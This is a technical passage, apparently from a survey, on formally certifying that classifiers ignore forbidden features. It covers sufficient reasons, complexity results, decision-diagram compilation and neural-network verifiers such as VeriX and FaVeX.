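Logicians have long used a similar idea to simplify formulas. A prime implicant cover is a set of prime implicants that, when joined with "or", is equivalent to the whole formula. If a cover of the admissions contains only permitted features, the auditor does not need to explain the denials, because the cover fully specifies who is admitted and everyone else is denied.

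A cover can leave out some prime implicants, which is harmless for questions about the whole model but can mislead an auditor about a single decision. Darwiche and Hirth give the example "(X and Z) or (Y and not Z)". Its two parts form a cover, but "X and Y" is a third prime implicant. For the input where all three features are true, an explanation tool that relies on the cover may find only {X, Z}. If Z were forbidden, the decision would look biased, but it is not, because {X, Y} is also sufficient and excludes Z. The model is still biased, because Z decides the outcome whenever exactly one of X and Y is true.

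The main drawback of covers is their size. Suppose a model ignores every forbidden feature and returns 1 when an odd number of its 30 permitted features are true. Changing any one of the 30 flips the decision, so every sufficient reason contains all of them, and a cover of the whole input space needs 2^30 reasons, or more than a billion. Listing them all would be an impractical way to prove that the model ignores the forbidden features.

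### One set of features for every decision

A shorter proof uses a single set of features for all inputs. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call S a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient set for every decision the model can make:

for all v and all x: if x_S = v_S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

If S is the set of permitted features, this is the definition of whole-model independence. A model is therefore independent of its forbidden features exactly when it has a global sufficient reason containing only permitted features.

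A global sufficient reason is a list of the features someone would need to know about an applicant to work out the decision. Unlike the reasons in a cover, it does not specify any values. Grades and the exam result are enough for the rule "G and E", while the original rule requires all four features.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose that S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and that inputs x and y agree on all the features that S and T share. Construct an input w that copies x on the features in S and y on all the others. Since w agrees with x on S, it gets the same decision as x. It also agrees with y on T, because it copies y on the part of T outside S, and x and y agree on the shared part. So w also gets the same decision as y, which means that x and y get the same decision. The shared features are therefore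 a global sufficient reason by themselves. If S and T were different and both minimal, their shared part would be a smaller global sufficient reason, contradicting their minimality. The proof also works for continuous features, but it assumes that w is a possible input. A later section covers constraints that can make w impossible.

A single decision can have many minimal sufficient reasons. In an example from the same paper, a model returns 1 if at least half of its features are true. With 20 features, the decision when all are true has 184,756 such reasons, one for each way to choose ten features. The order in which an auditor deletes features determines which reason they find. But when an auditor applies deletion to the whole model, checking each time whether the remaining features fix every decision, any order leads to the same set. A forbidden feature in that set proves that the model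 is biased.

The minimal global set also divides the features into two groups, leaving none that matter only in combination with others. Each feature in the set is necessary for at least one decision, meaning that changing it alone can flip that decision. The remaining features are redundant for every decision, so they appear in no sufficient reason.

Ignatiev and colleagues show that an auditor of the whole model needs to consider only pairs of inputs that differ in one forbidden feature. This holds even in Bob's case, where changing sex or hometown alone made no difference but changing both did. Changing Bob's sex gives Heather, who also gets in. Changing her hometown then gives Nancy, who does not. Whenever the first and last decisions in such a chain differ, the decision must change at some step, and here it changes when only the hometown does. Separate certificates for sex and hometown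 are therefore safe for the whole model, although they would have been unsafe for Bob's decision.

Bassan and colleagues also worked out how hard these questions are to answer for three types of model. In the table, "fast" means that running time grows at most polynomially with model size. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier. "Second level" means complete for a class one level above NP and coNP.

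| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features fix one given decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Does it fix every decision? | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features fix one given decision? | NP-complete | fast | second level |
| Do some k or fewer features fix every decision? | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
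| Is this feature in no sufficient reason for one given decision? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | second level |
| Is it in no sufficient reason for any decision? | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The second and last rows matter most for certification. An auditor can answer both questions for a decision tree by comparing its leaves, the endpoints where the tree assigns a class. The model is biased if two leaves assign different classes and the paths to them do not require different values of any permitted feature. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs of leaves, which a computer can check quickly.

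Linear models are also hard to certify, which is more surprising because many people consider them easy to interpret. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To check one decision, an auditor sets the free features to the values that lower the total most, then to those that raise it most, and sees whether the total crosses the threshold. To certify the whole model, the auditor has to know whether any combination of permitted values can bring the total close enough to the threshold for a forbidden feature to change the decision.

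For example, suppose three permitted true-or-false features have weights of 4, 6 and 10, a forbidden feature has a weight of 0.5, and the model approves applications with a total above 7.25. The forbidden feature could change a decision only if the permitted features added up to 7, which is impossible because their weights are all even. The model therefore ignores the forbidden feature even though its weight is not zero. If the threshold were 10.25, the forbidden feature would decide every case in which the permitted features add up to 10. Bassan and colleagues use this construction to show that certifying a linear model is at least as hard as proving that no subset of a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. The difficulty arises when there are many large weights. On a scorecard with small whole-number points, a program can list all the totals that the permitted features can reach.

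For neural networks, the whole-model questions are coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But finding the minimal global set takes only one verifier query per feature. In the worst case, this is easier than finding the smallest sufficient set for a single decision.

### Searching for a pair of inputs

An auditor who only wants to know whether the model is independent can skip computing reasons and search for two inputs that agree on the permitted features but get different decisions. The first section describes this search, which uses two copies of the classifier. Cooper and Bousdira show that it takes one call to a SAT solver if the classifier and any constraints can be written as Boolean formulas.

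They also prove that the problem is coNP-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in coNP. They start with a problem known to be coNP-complete, deciding whether a formula made of "and" terms joined by "or" is true for every input. From the formula, they build a classifier with one additional feature, which is forbidden. The classifier returns 1 when this feature is 1 and the value of the formula when it is 0, so the feature makes no difference exactly when the formula is always true. A method that could quickly certify every classifier would therefore solve every problem in coNP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

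This is a result about the worst case, and trained models may be much easier. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the search on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their criterion of fairness is whole-model independence. They used four datasets that are common in fairness research:

- Compas, on whether criminal defendants reoffend;
- Adult, on whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year;
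- German, on credit risk;
- Ricci, on the promotion exam for firefighters that led to a US Supreme Court case.

For each dataset, they trained ten models with 50 trees per class, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. They tested each model separately for each forbidden feature, such as sex, age or race, for a total of 110 tests.

The models passed only two of the 110 tests, both for Compas models and the racial category "Other". In the remaining 108, the model depended on the forbidden feature. The paper describes this as unsurprising, since the models were trained without any information about which features were forbidden.

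| Dataset | True-or-false features after conversion | Average time per test (seconds) | Longest test (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 46 | 0.56 | 3.37 |
| Adult | 65 | 12.22 | 63.77 |
| German | 1,073 | 87.08 | 1,062.32 |
| Ricci | 235 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that testing is practical for boosted trees of medium size. The running times support this for finding bias, but they are weaker evidence about certification. In 108 tests the solver could stop as soon as it found a pair, and in only two it had to prove that no pair existed, which is harder in theory. The failures also call for caution, because some of the pairs may include a person recorded under two races at once. The researchers converted race into several true-or-false features, and their formula does not rule out impossible combinations.

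The researchers also asked whether the training data forced the models to be biased. They call a dataset biased if two records agree on all permitted features but differ in both their forbidden features and their class. No model can classify both records correctly without using a forbidden feature. Compas and Adult contain such pairs, while German and Ricci do not. The German and Ricci models failed the test even though their data did not require them to use the forbidden features.

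However, a clean result for a dataset can be almost meaningless. As the authors note, if a bank's records include account numbers as a permitted feature, no two records agree on all permitted features, so the dataset can never count as biased. The German data may be clean largely for this reason, since it has 1,000 records and 1,073 true-or-false features.

For two of the datasets, the researchers then built short lists of rules that could not use the forbidden features. On Ricci, such rules could classify every record correctly, but they contained 68 conditions. A version with seven conditions classified 97.5 percent of the records correctly. On Compas, the highest possible accuracy was 69.73 percent, and a short list of rules reached 66.32 percent. Some of the Compas errors would occur even if the rules could use the forbidden features, because the data include people with identical features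 but different outcomes, and no model can classify all of them correctly.

### What explanations add to the certificate

If the search proves that no pair exists, explanations can't strengthen the certificate because, by Theorem 5, no sufficient reason for any decision will contain a forbidden feature. The reasons would still show which permitted features led to a decision.

Explanations become more useful when the model fails, as almost all of the boosted trees did. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a bank whose model refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman. An unemployed woman is refused and asks whether this was because of her sex. A search for a pair could return an employed woman and an employed man, which proves that the model is biased but does not answer her question. Her refusal has two sufficient reasons. Being unemployed was enough, so the bank would also have refused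 her if she had been a man. Being a woman was enough too, so it would still have refused her if she had found a job. If she complains, she and the bank can each cite the reason that supports their side.

Reasons can also certify part of a biased model. The college could use its model only for the 12 inputs covered by {G, E} and {not G}, and send applicants with good grades and a failed exam to an admissions committee. Sex and hometown would then have no effect on any decision the model makes.

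## Compiling a classifier into a circuit that answers exactly

With the methods described so far, an auditor has to call a verifier again for each new decision or set of forbidden features, and any call may take a long time. In knowledge compilation, a program called a compiler does the slow work once, at the start, by rewriting the classifier as a Boolean circuit that returns the same class for every input. Because the circuit has a restricted structure, the auditor can answer many questions in time proportional to the circuit's size. The compiler may need hours or run out of memory, and the auditor has to run it again whenever the developer retrains the model.

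A classifier can be compiled into a circuit even if it isn't written as logical rules. Darwiche describes a model that computes the probability of pregnancy from a blood test, a urine test and a scan, and compares it with a threshold. Each result is either positive or negative, so the model has only eight possible inputs, and its decisions on them form a Boolean function. For Susan, a patient who tests positive on all three, the compiled circuit shows that the scan result alone is enough for the model to classify her as pregnant, and so are the blood and urine results together.

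### Reading independence off a decision diagram

The simplest of these circuits is the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a flowchart that tests one true-or-false feature at each node and tests the features in the same order along every path. The table gives an OBDD for the college's original admission rule.

| Node | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| G (good grades) | go to E | deny |
| E (exam passed) | admit | go to M |
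| M (male) | admit | go to R |
| R (rich hometown) | admit | deny |

Nancy's path runs through all four nodes and ends at "deny". Four nodes are enough for all 16 inputs because most paths end early.

An OBDD is reduced when neither of two simplifications can be applied. If both exits of a node lead to the same place, the compiler deletes the node. If two nodes test the same feature and have the same exits, it merges them. For any given order of features, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced OBDD, a standard result that *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) restates.

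In a reduced OBDD, some node tests a feature exactly when the function depends on that feature. If no node tests M, changing M never changes the path, so M can't affect any decision. If some node does test M, some setting of the earlier features leads to that node, and its two branches lead to different nodes. In a reduced diagram, different nodes represent different functions of the remaining features, so some setting of those features leads to "admit" from one branch and "deny" from the other. Together, the two settings give a pair of inputs that differ only in M and get different decisions.

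An auditor can therefore check whole-model independence by reading the node labels. In the table, good grades and a failed exam lead to the M node, whose exits give different results when R is false, as they do for Scott and Nancy. If the college changed its rule to "G and E", the diagram would have only G and E nodes, and the absence of M and R would prove that the rule ignores them. The rule "(G and M) or (G and not M)" also passes, because both exits of its M node lead to "admit" and the compiler deletes the node.

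This certificate can be far shorter than a collection of sufficient reasons. The previous section's model checks whether an odd number of 30 features are true. A cover for it needs more than a billion reasons, but its reduced OBDD has only 59 nodes. The OBDD has one node for the first feature and two for each later feature, one for when the number of true features so far is even and one for when it is odd.

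The diagram's size, however, depends heavily on the order in which it tests the features. Suppose a rule approves anyone who meets both conditions in at least one of 20 pairs. The diagram has 40 nodes if it tests the two conditions of each pair one after the other, but more than two million if it tests the first condition of every pair before any of the second ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, note that finding the best order is NP-hard.

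### Two more flexible circuits

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on whole conditions instead of single features. At each branching point, exactly one condition is true for any input, and each condition leads to a smaller circuit over a separate group of features. If the permitted features of the college's rule come first, the SDD has three branches:

- "G and E" leads to "admit".
- "G and not E" leads to "M or R".
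- "not G" leads to "deny".

These branches correspond to the rows of the original table, with the two rows for poor grades combined. The decisions in the second branch are biased, because it is the only branch where the result still depends on the forbidden features. Every OBDD is also an SDD, and Darwiche cites a proof that SDDs can be exponentially smaller.

A Decision-DNNF (DNNF is short for "decomposable negation normal form") is closer to the flowchart. It consists of and-gates and or-gates, where each or-gate tests one feature X. The or-gate's two inputs have the form "X and μ" and "not X and ν", where μ and ν are the circuits for the two values of X. The inputs to an and-gate may not share features. Any OBDD node fits this pattern, with its exits as μ and ν, but a Decision-DNNF may test features in a different order on each branch. According to Darwiche and Marquis, neither SDDs nor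 Decision-DNNFs are always more compact than the other.

If a forbidden feature is missing from a model's Decision-DNNF, the model ignores it. But a Decision-DNNF has no unique reduced form, so a feature can appear in the circuit even when the model ignores it. For example, "(X and Y) or (not X and Y)" contains X but is equivalent to Y.

### From the circuit to the complete reason

A circuit also gives an auditor the complete reason for a single decision, which joins all its sufficient reasons with "or", without listing them one by one. Darwiche and Hirth compute it as a circuit in two steps, each of which takes time proportional to the size of the Decision-DNNF:

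1. Consensus: to every or-gate with inputs "X and μ" and "not X and ν", add a third input, "μ and ν".
2. Filtering: replace every feature value that the explained input does not have with 0.

The first step doesn't change any decision, because if μ and ν are both true, the or-gate was already true whichever value X had. But the new input makes explicit that X is unnecessary in that case. The second step then removes every way of reaching the decision that relies on something the applicant lacks.

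The next table shows both steps for Lisa, who has good grades, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich hometown. It works upward from the last node of the OBDD, with constants already simplified. Lowercase m and e stand for the finished circuits at nodes M and E.

| Node | Original circuit | After consensus | After filtering for Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | R | R |
| M | M or (not M and R) | M or (not M and R) or R | R |
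| E | E or (not E and m) | E or (not E and m) or m | E or R |
| G | G and e | G and e | G and (E or R) |

The last entry is Lisa's complete reason. Multiplying it out gives her two sufficient reasons, {G, E} and {G, R}. Without the consensus step, filtering would replace "not E and m" with 0 at node E and leave only "G and E", losing {G, R}. To explain a denial, the auditor applies the same steps to a circuit for the opposite rule. For an OBDD, getting that circuit only requires swapping "admit" and "deny".

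Darwiche and Hirth's Theorem 6 turns the complete reason into a test for bias. The auditor replaces every permitted feature value in it with 1. The decision is unbiased if the result is true for all values of the forbidden features, and biased otherwise. Lisa's complete reason becomes "1 and (1 or R)", which is always true, so her decision is unbiased. Bob's is "G and (M or R)", which becomes "M or R". This is false when M and R are both false, so his admission is biased. The test works because a sufficient reason with only permitted features becomes 1 and makes the whole expression true, while any other sufficient reason still requires at least one forbidden feature.

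After filtering, each feature appears only with the value it has in the explained input. Flipping every forbidden feature is therefore the least favorable case for the complete reason, so the test needs only one evaluation. Flipping them all in the original classifier instead can miss bias. Darwiche and Hirth give the rule "(X and Y and Z) or (not X and not Y and Z)" and an input where all three are true. If X and Y are forbidden, flipping both leaves the decision unchanged, although flipping either one alone reverses it. The only sufficient reason is {X, Y, Z}, so the test on the complete reason correctly reports bias.

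An auditor with an OBDD can check a single decision even more simply, by following the applicant's values at permitted nodes and both branches at forbidden ones. The decision is biased if both "admit" and "deny" can be reached. The complete reason is more useful for follow-up questions, such as which feature values appear in every sufficient reason. Changing any one of these values alone would reverse the decision. Lisa has only one such value, her good grades.

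### Robin, Scott and the rich hometown

Darwiche and Hirth apply the method to Robin's case from the previous section, where rich hometown (R) is the only forbidden feature. The other features are passing the exam (E), being a first-time applicant (F), good grades (G) and work experience (W). Robin has all five. A new applicant, also named Scott, differs from Robin only in having applied before. The classifier admits both.

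| Sufficient reason | Robin | Scott |
|---|---|---|
| E, G, R | yes | yes |
| E, W, R | yes | yes |
| G, W, R | yes | yes |
| E, F, G | yes | no |
| E, F, W | yes | no |
| E, not F, R | no | yes |

Two of Robin's five reasons do not contain R, so that admission is unbiased. All four of Scott's reasons contain R, so his admission is biased. If he did not come from a rich hometown, the classifier would deny him because of that and his earlier application.

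Darwiche and Marquis later showed that consensus and filtering together carry out a single logical operation, which they call universal literal quantification. It also takes linear time on SDDs, and it is especially simple for a rule written as a list of conditions that must all hold. This classifier is equivalent to

(E or G) and (E or R) and (E or W) and (F or R) and (not F or G or W).

We get an applicant's complete reason by deleting every alternative that the applicant doesn't satisfy. For Scott, "F or R" becomes "R", and no permitted feature can replace R. For Robin, it stays "F or R", and being a first-time applicant is enough to satisfy it.

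Their method for finding all the biased decisions at once, which an earlier section applied to the college's original rule, also works here. Six of the 32 possible inputs are biased admissions. Each has a counterpart from a different hometown whom the classifier denies, so 12 decisions are biased. An auditor can add conditions to the formula that describes the biased decisions and find, for example, that the applicants who were admitted with bias despite failing the exam all have good grades and work experience.

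### When an incomplete list of reasons is enough

As the previous section showed, an explanation tool that works from an incomplete list of prime implicants can make an unbiased decision look biased. Darwiche and Hirth point out that Shih and colleagues' algorithm for listing reasons can have this problem because it is adapted from a method for computing covers.

For the whole model, however, any list of prime implicants equivalent to the classifier is enough to determine whether it ignores the forbidden feature Z. If no entry contains Z, the list is a formula for the classifier without Z, so the classifier ignores Z. If an entry has the form "T and Z", where T stands for its other feature values, the classifier depends on Z. Since the entry is prime, T alone does not guarantee the decision, so some input that satisfies T gets the opposite result. Z must be false in that input, or the full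 entry would apply. Changing only Z to true makes the entry apply and reverses the decision. The same argument works for entries that contain "not Z".

The entries have to be prime, because otherwise the list can contain a feature that doesn't affect the result. For example, "(X and Z) or (X and not Z)" contains Z twice but is equivalent to X.

### Compiled Bayesian network classifiers

A Bayesian network classifier represents features and classes as variables linked by conditional probabilities and typically returns the most probable class. Trying every input is feasible only for small models. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) presents a compiler that avoids much of this work by detecting when the remaining features can no longer change the predicted class.

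Suppose the compiler has fixed some features to the values u and has not yet fixed the others, whose values are v. Let s range over the states of the variables that connect the two groups. The difference between the probabilities of classes i and j is then

P(i, u, v) − P(j, u, v) = the sum over s of [P(i, u, s) − P(j, u, s)] × P(v | s).

The factors P(v | s) are never negative. If the bracket is zero or negative for every s, class i cannot be more probable than class j for any v, so the compiler can rule out class i for all those inputs without checking each one.

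Zhang and Darwiche tested the compiler on 554 problems with 13 to 30 features, allowing four hours for each. It solved 492, while the best earlier compiler for networks of any structure solved 166. The table compares the two compilers on four hard problems from one network, each with 22 true-or-false features.

| Class variable | Time, earlier compiler | Time, new compiler | Earlier circuit (nodes) | New circuit (nodes) |
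|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 3.3 hours | 12 seconds | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 6.8 hours | 30 seconds | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 7.4 hours | 32 minutes | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 7.6 hours | 4.4 minutes | 2,107 | 1,725 |

Each problem has 4,194,304 possible inputs, so a circuit with a few thousand nodes is a compact record of the model's behavior. The new compiler handles more than two classes, and auditors can compute complete reasons from its circuits in linear time. But these circuits are not reduced OBDDs, so finding a forbidden feature in one doesn't prove that the model depends on it. The compiler also failed on 62 problems with no more than 30 features, and many lending models use more.

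### Compiled neural networks

Neural networks are harder to compile because their neurons usually pass on real numbers. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, therefore used neurons that output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are also 0 or 1, every neuron is a Boolean function. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when

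1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

requires A or B when C is 0, and both A and B when C is 1. The researchers compiled each neuron separately, connected the results in the same way as the neurons, and turned the combined circuit into an SDD.

Their main example is a neural network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The network has two layers of small filters followed by a single output neuron, and it classified 98.74 percent of the test images correctly. The SDD compiled from it has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, and represents the network's output for all 2^256 possible images.

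Shi and colleagues used such a circuit to find the pixels that the network ignores. Many are along the right and bottom borders, where no filter reaches. Another block is closer to the middle, where a filter covers the pixels but its output never affects the final decision. If a watermark occupied only ignored pixels, the hospital would have the certificate it wanted, valid for every image the network could receive.

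Such a certificate guarantees little about the quality of the network's decisions. For one image of a zero, just three white pixels are a sufficient reason for the same network's classification. The researchers filled in the other 253 pixels so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero.

An SDD can also show whether turning on a pixel can change the decision in one direction for some images and in the opposite direction for others. If a model fails the independence test, an auditor could use this to check whether a forbidden feature, such as being male, always favors the same outcome.

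Zhang and colleagues later handled larger networks, with up to 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and four internal blocks of layers. Earlier work that built the diagrams by querying the network had reached only about 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. However, their tool compiles the network's behavior only within a chosen region of inputs, so the diagram proves nothing about inputs outside it. If the region consisted of all versions of one X-ray with different watermark pixels, the diagram would settle whether that diagnosis is biased, but not whether the whole model ignores watermarks.

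### Why the circuits grow

An OBDD can grow large even for a single neuron. It adds up the weighted inputs one at a time and needs a separate node for each running total that could still lead to a different outcome. After k inputs, there may be 2^k different totals. If the weights are small whole numbers, many input combinations share a total, and the diagram stays small. Shi and colleagues give a size bound proportional to n × W for n inputs, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Each additional decimal digit of precision makes W about ten times larger.

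They measured the effect by training a single neuron on all 256 pixels with ten random seeds. The neuron's average accuracy was about 97.8 percent with one digit of precision and 98.6 percent with two. The OBDD's size grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits the compiler ran out of memory in all ten cases.

The networks of Zhang and colleagues use only +1 and −1 as weights, so each neuron just checks whether at least k of its n inputs have the preferred value. This check takes on the order of k × (n − k) nodes, or at most about 154,000 nodes for a neuron with 784 inputs.

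Even if each neuron has a small diagram, the network's circuit can be large. Combining two SDDs of sizes s and t can take time proportional to s × t, and compiling a network requires many such combinations in a row. The circuit's size can also vary unpredictably. Shi and colleagues trained two networks with the same design to distinguish ones from twos, changing only the random seed, and got SDDs of 1,298 and 203 nodes.

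Better compilers cannot remove the worst case. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) cites a proof that some functions a single neuron can compute require OBDDs of exponential size. More generally, an auditor can quickly check whole-model independence on a reduced OBDD, so a compiler that always produced one quickly would give a fast solution to a coNP-complete problem.

The number of features alone is a poor guide to how hard compilation is. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no SDD compiler can handle the rules of a 6-by-6 Sudoku, while a more permissive kind of compiler can handle them but fails on the usual 9-by-9 version. The standard encoding of the 6-by-6 puzzle has 216 true-or-false variables, fewer than the 256 pixels of the digit images.

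Some compilers are approximate. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* describes one for some Bayesian network classifiers. But an approximate circuit may differ from the classifier on a small share of inputs, and those may be the only inputs where the forbidden feature matters.

An auditor who only needs to know whether the whole model ignores the forbidden features is therefore usually better off making one call to a SAT solver. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that SAT-based methods scale better than compilation. Compilation is worthwhile when the auditor has many questions about the same model or needs counts, such as the exact share of possible inputs with biased decisions.

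### What changes when a network becomes binary

A certificate from a compiled circuit applies to the function that the compiler received. For a Bayesian network classifier with discrete features, that function can be the original model. But Shi and colleagues trained their digit network with smooth activation functions, then replaced them with step functions. The result is a different classifier, and its decisions may differ from the trained network's. Zhang and colleagues warn that a network with simplified weights may not keep the original's properties.

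The linear model from the previous section shows how this could produce a misleading certificate. With a threshold of 10.25, the forbidden feature decides some cases despite its weight of only 0.5. If a developer dropped the decimals to make the model easier to compile, that weight would become 0. The compiler would correctly certify that the simplified model ignores the feature, but the original model would still use it.

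A hospital or lender can avoid this problem by using the simplified model for its actual decisions. It would then have to accept any loss of accuracy, which was small for the digit images but could be larger for other tasks.

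## How far sufficient reasons reach on neural networks

Most trained neural networks are too large to compile into a circuit. To get a sufficient reason for one of their decisions, an auditor has to return to the deletion algorithm, which frees one feature at a time and calls a verifier at every step. The running time depends on how many calls the algorithm makes and how long each one takes.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) compares the number of calls for different tasks, building on a 2020 complexity analysis by Barceló et al. The table applies these counts to MNIST's images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

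| Task for one decision | Verifier calls with n features | Calls with 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | 1 | 1 |
| Find a sufficient reason by deletion | n | 784 |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | up to 2^n | up to about 10^236 |

Each call can also be slow, because checking even one set is coNP-complete for neural networks. Researchers therefore usually settle for a reason found by deletion instead of looking for the smallest one. The direct test for bias needs only the first row, and the hundreds of other calls widen the coverage.

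### Bounding and splitting

Most of the work on verified explanations concerns networks of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes as an example:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

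score of class A = h1 + h2 and score of class B = h1 − h2.

The input x1 can range from 0 to 0.7, and x2 from 0.2 to 0.5. When x1 is 0.7 and x2 is 0.2, class A scores 1.4 and class B scores 0.4, so the decision is A.

Suppose the deletion algorithm frees x2 first. The verifier replaces the value 0.2 with the range from 0.2 to 0.5 and works out a range for each neuron in turn. h1 lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and h2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Class A therefore scores at least 1.1 and class B at most 1.0, so the model always predicts A and x2 can stay free. The proof took only a few additions.

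If the algorithm frees x1 first, with x2 fixed at 0.2, the same method gives no answer. Class A scores at least 0.2 and class B at most 0.9, so the ranges overlap. This is partly because the method assumes a low h1 for A's worst score and a high h1 for B's best score, although both scores use the same h1. More precise verifiers track linear formulas instead of separate ranges. Here the difference between the scores is 2 × h2, so h1 cancels out.

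The verifier must still check whether h2 is always positive. The input to h2, x1 − 0.2, can be negative or positive, so the verifier considers two cases. If x1 is above 0.2, h2 is positive and A wins. If x1 is 0.2 or less, h2 is 0 and the classes tie. Gomes and colleagues require the winning class to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a counterexample, and the algorithm keeps x1. Either order gives the reason {x1}.

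Larger verifiers repeat these steps in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds, and if the result is inconclusive, they pick a neuron whose input could have either sign, split on that sign and compute bounds again for each case. They also run the network on promising inputs to look for a counterexample. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided neurons may produce a million cases, and thousands may produce far more than any computer could check. In practice, the user sets a time limit, and some calls end without an answer.

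### Guarantees that cover only small changes

One way to leave fewer neurons undecided is to let the free features vary less. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, noted that existing methods could explain networks with only about 20 ReLUs, and proposed a weaker guarantee. For a chosen radius ε, a set S is sufficient within that distance of the input v when

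for all x: if x_S = v_S and the distance between x and v is at most ε, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A distance-restricted reason is a set of features that meets this condition and has no smaller subset that also meets it. Researchers usually measure distance by the largest change to any one feature, so each free feature may change by at most ε.

This turns each step of the deletion algorithm into a problem that many verifiers could already solve. Small, often invisible changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and researchers had built verifiers to prove that no such change exists near a given input. Huang and Marques-Silva show that any of these verifiers can compute distance-restricted reasons if it is sound, complete and able to hold chosen features fixed.

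The experiments used 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, about 15 times as many ReLUs as earlier methods could handle. Part of this gain came from requiring an explanation to hold only within a set radius of the input. The experiments covered decisions at three random inputs per network, with radii of 0.05 and 0.1, and allowed the verifier 4,800 seconds per call. The larger radius took longer. Each explanation needed only five calls, one for each input feature, which also kept the task manageable.

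Explaining an image takes hundreds of calls, so later methods tried to make fewer. VeriX, from 2023, frees pixels one at a time. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free a whole batch at once and splits the batch in half if that fails. Both tools first sort the pixels, aiming to put the least important first, because the order affects how many pixels end up in the reason. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compared the two tools' orders on a traffic-sign recognition network with 20 ReLUs. Reasons averaged 737 pixels with the VeriX order and 357 with the VeriX+ order.

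### From 20 to 230,000 neurons

De Palma and colleagues built a faster tool, FaVeX, and tested it on networks of four sizes. The table gives their results for handwritten digits, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | ReLUs | Largest change per pixel | Images tested | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 21 seconds |
| FC-50x2 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 48 seconds |
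| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 74 minutes |

FaVeX saves time in three ways. It frees pixels in batches, like VeriX+, but switches to single pixels once the verifier fails on a batch, because large batches rarely succeed after that. It can also start a verifier call from the case splits of the previous call, since the two problems differ by only one or a few pixels. Finally, it looks for a counterexample by taking the input that came closest to changing the last decision and varying only the newly freed pixel.

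On the two small networks, these changes made FaVeX up to 16 times faster than the VeriX+ search strategy running on the same verifier. The gain was smaller on larger networks. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, FaVeX took 21 percent less time than the VeriX+ strategy and only 5 percent less than freeing pixels one by one.

For the two large networks, De Palma and colleagues also changed the definition of an explanation. The standard algorithm keeps a feature fixed whenever the verifier runs out of time. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, the verifier found no counterexample for any pixel on either large network. Every pixel in those sufficient reasons was included because the verifier reached no answer, so nobody knows how many of the pixels are needed for the network's decision.

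The new definition sorts features into three groups:

- proved irrelevant, when the verifier shows that the decision holds with the feature free;
- counterexample found, when the verifier finds an input with a different decision;
- unknown, when the verifier reaches no answer.

The main difference from the standard algorithm is that the new method leaves unknown features free in later calls. Each call then covers a larger region with more inputs, so counterexamples are easier to find. The paper illustrates this with a small network with nine inputs. Both methods prove that features 1 to 5 are irrelevant, find a counterexample for feature 6 and get no answer for feature 7. The standard algorithm then fixes feature 7, proves feature 8 irrelevant and gets no answer for feature 9, so its explanation is {6, 7, 9}. The new method leaves feature 7 free and finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9,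 so its explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only feature 7 unknown.

| Network and images | Time, standard | Time, new | Pixels kept, standard | Pixels kept, new | Pixels with a counterexample, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 248 | 255 | 160 |
| CNN-3, photographs | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes | 461 | 462 | 210 |
| CNN-7, digits | 4.0 hours | 74 minutes | 452 | 457 | 207 |
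| CNN-7, photographs | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 731 | 733 | 467 |

The numbers are per-image averages over ten images for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7. Three images are too few to show much about how the time varies from image to image. Both networks were also favorable cases, because their developers had trained them to resist small changes to the input, using a method designed to make verification easier. An ordinary network of the same size would probably leave more pixels unknown.

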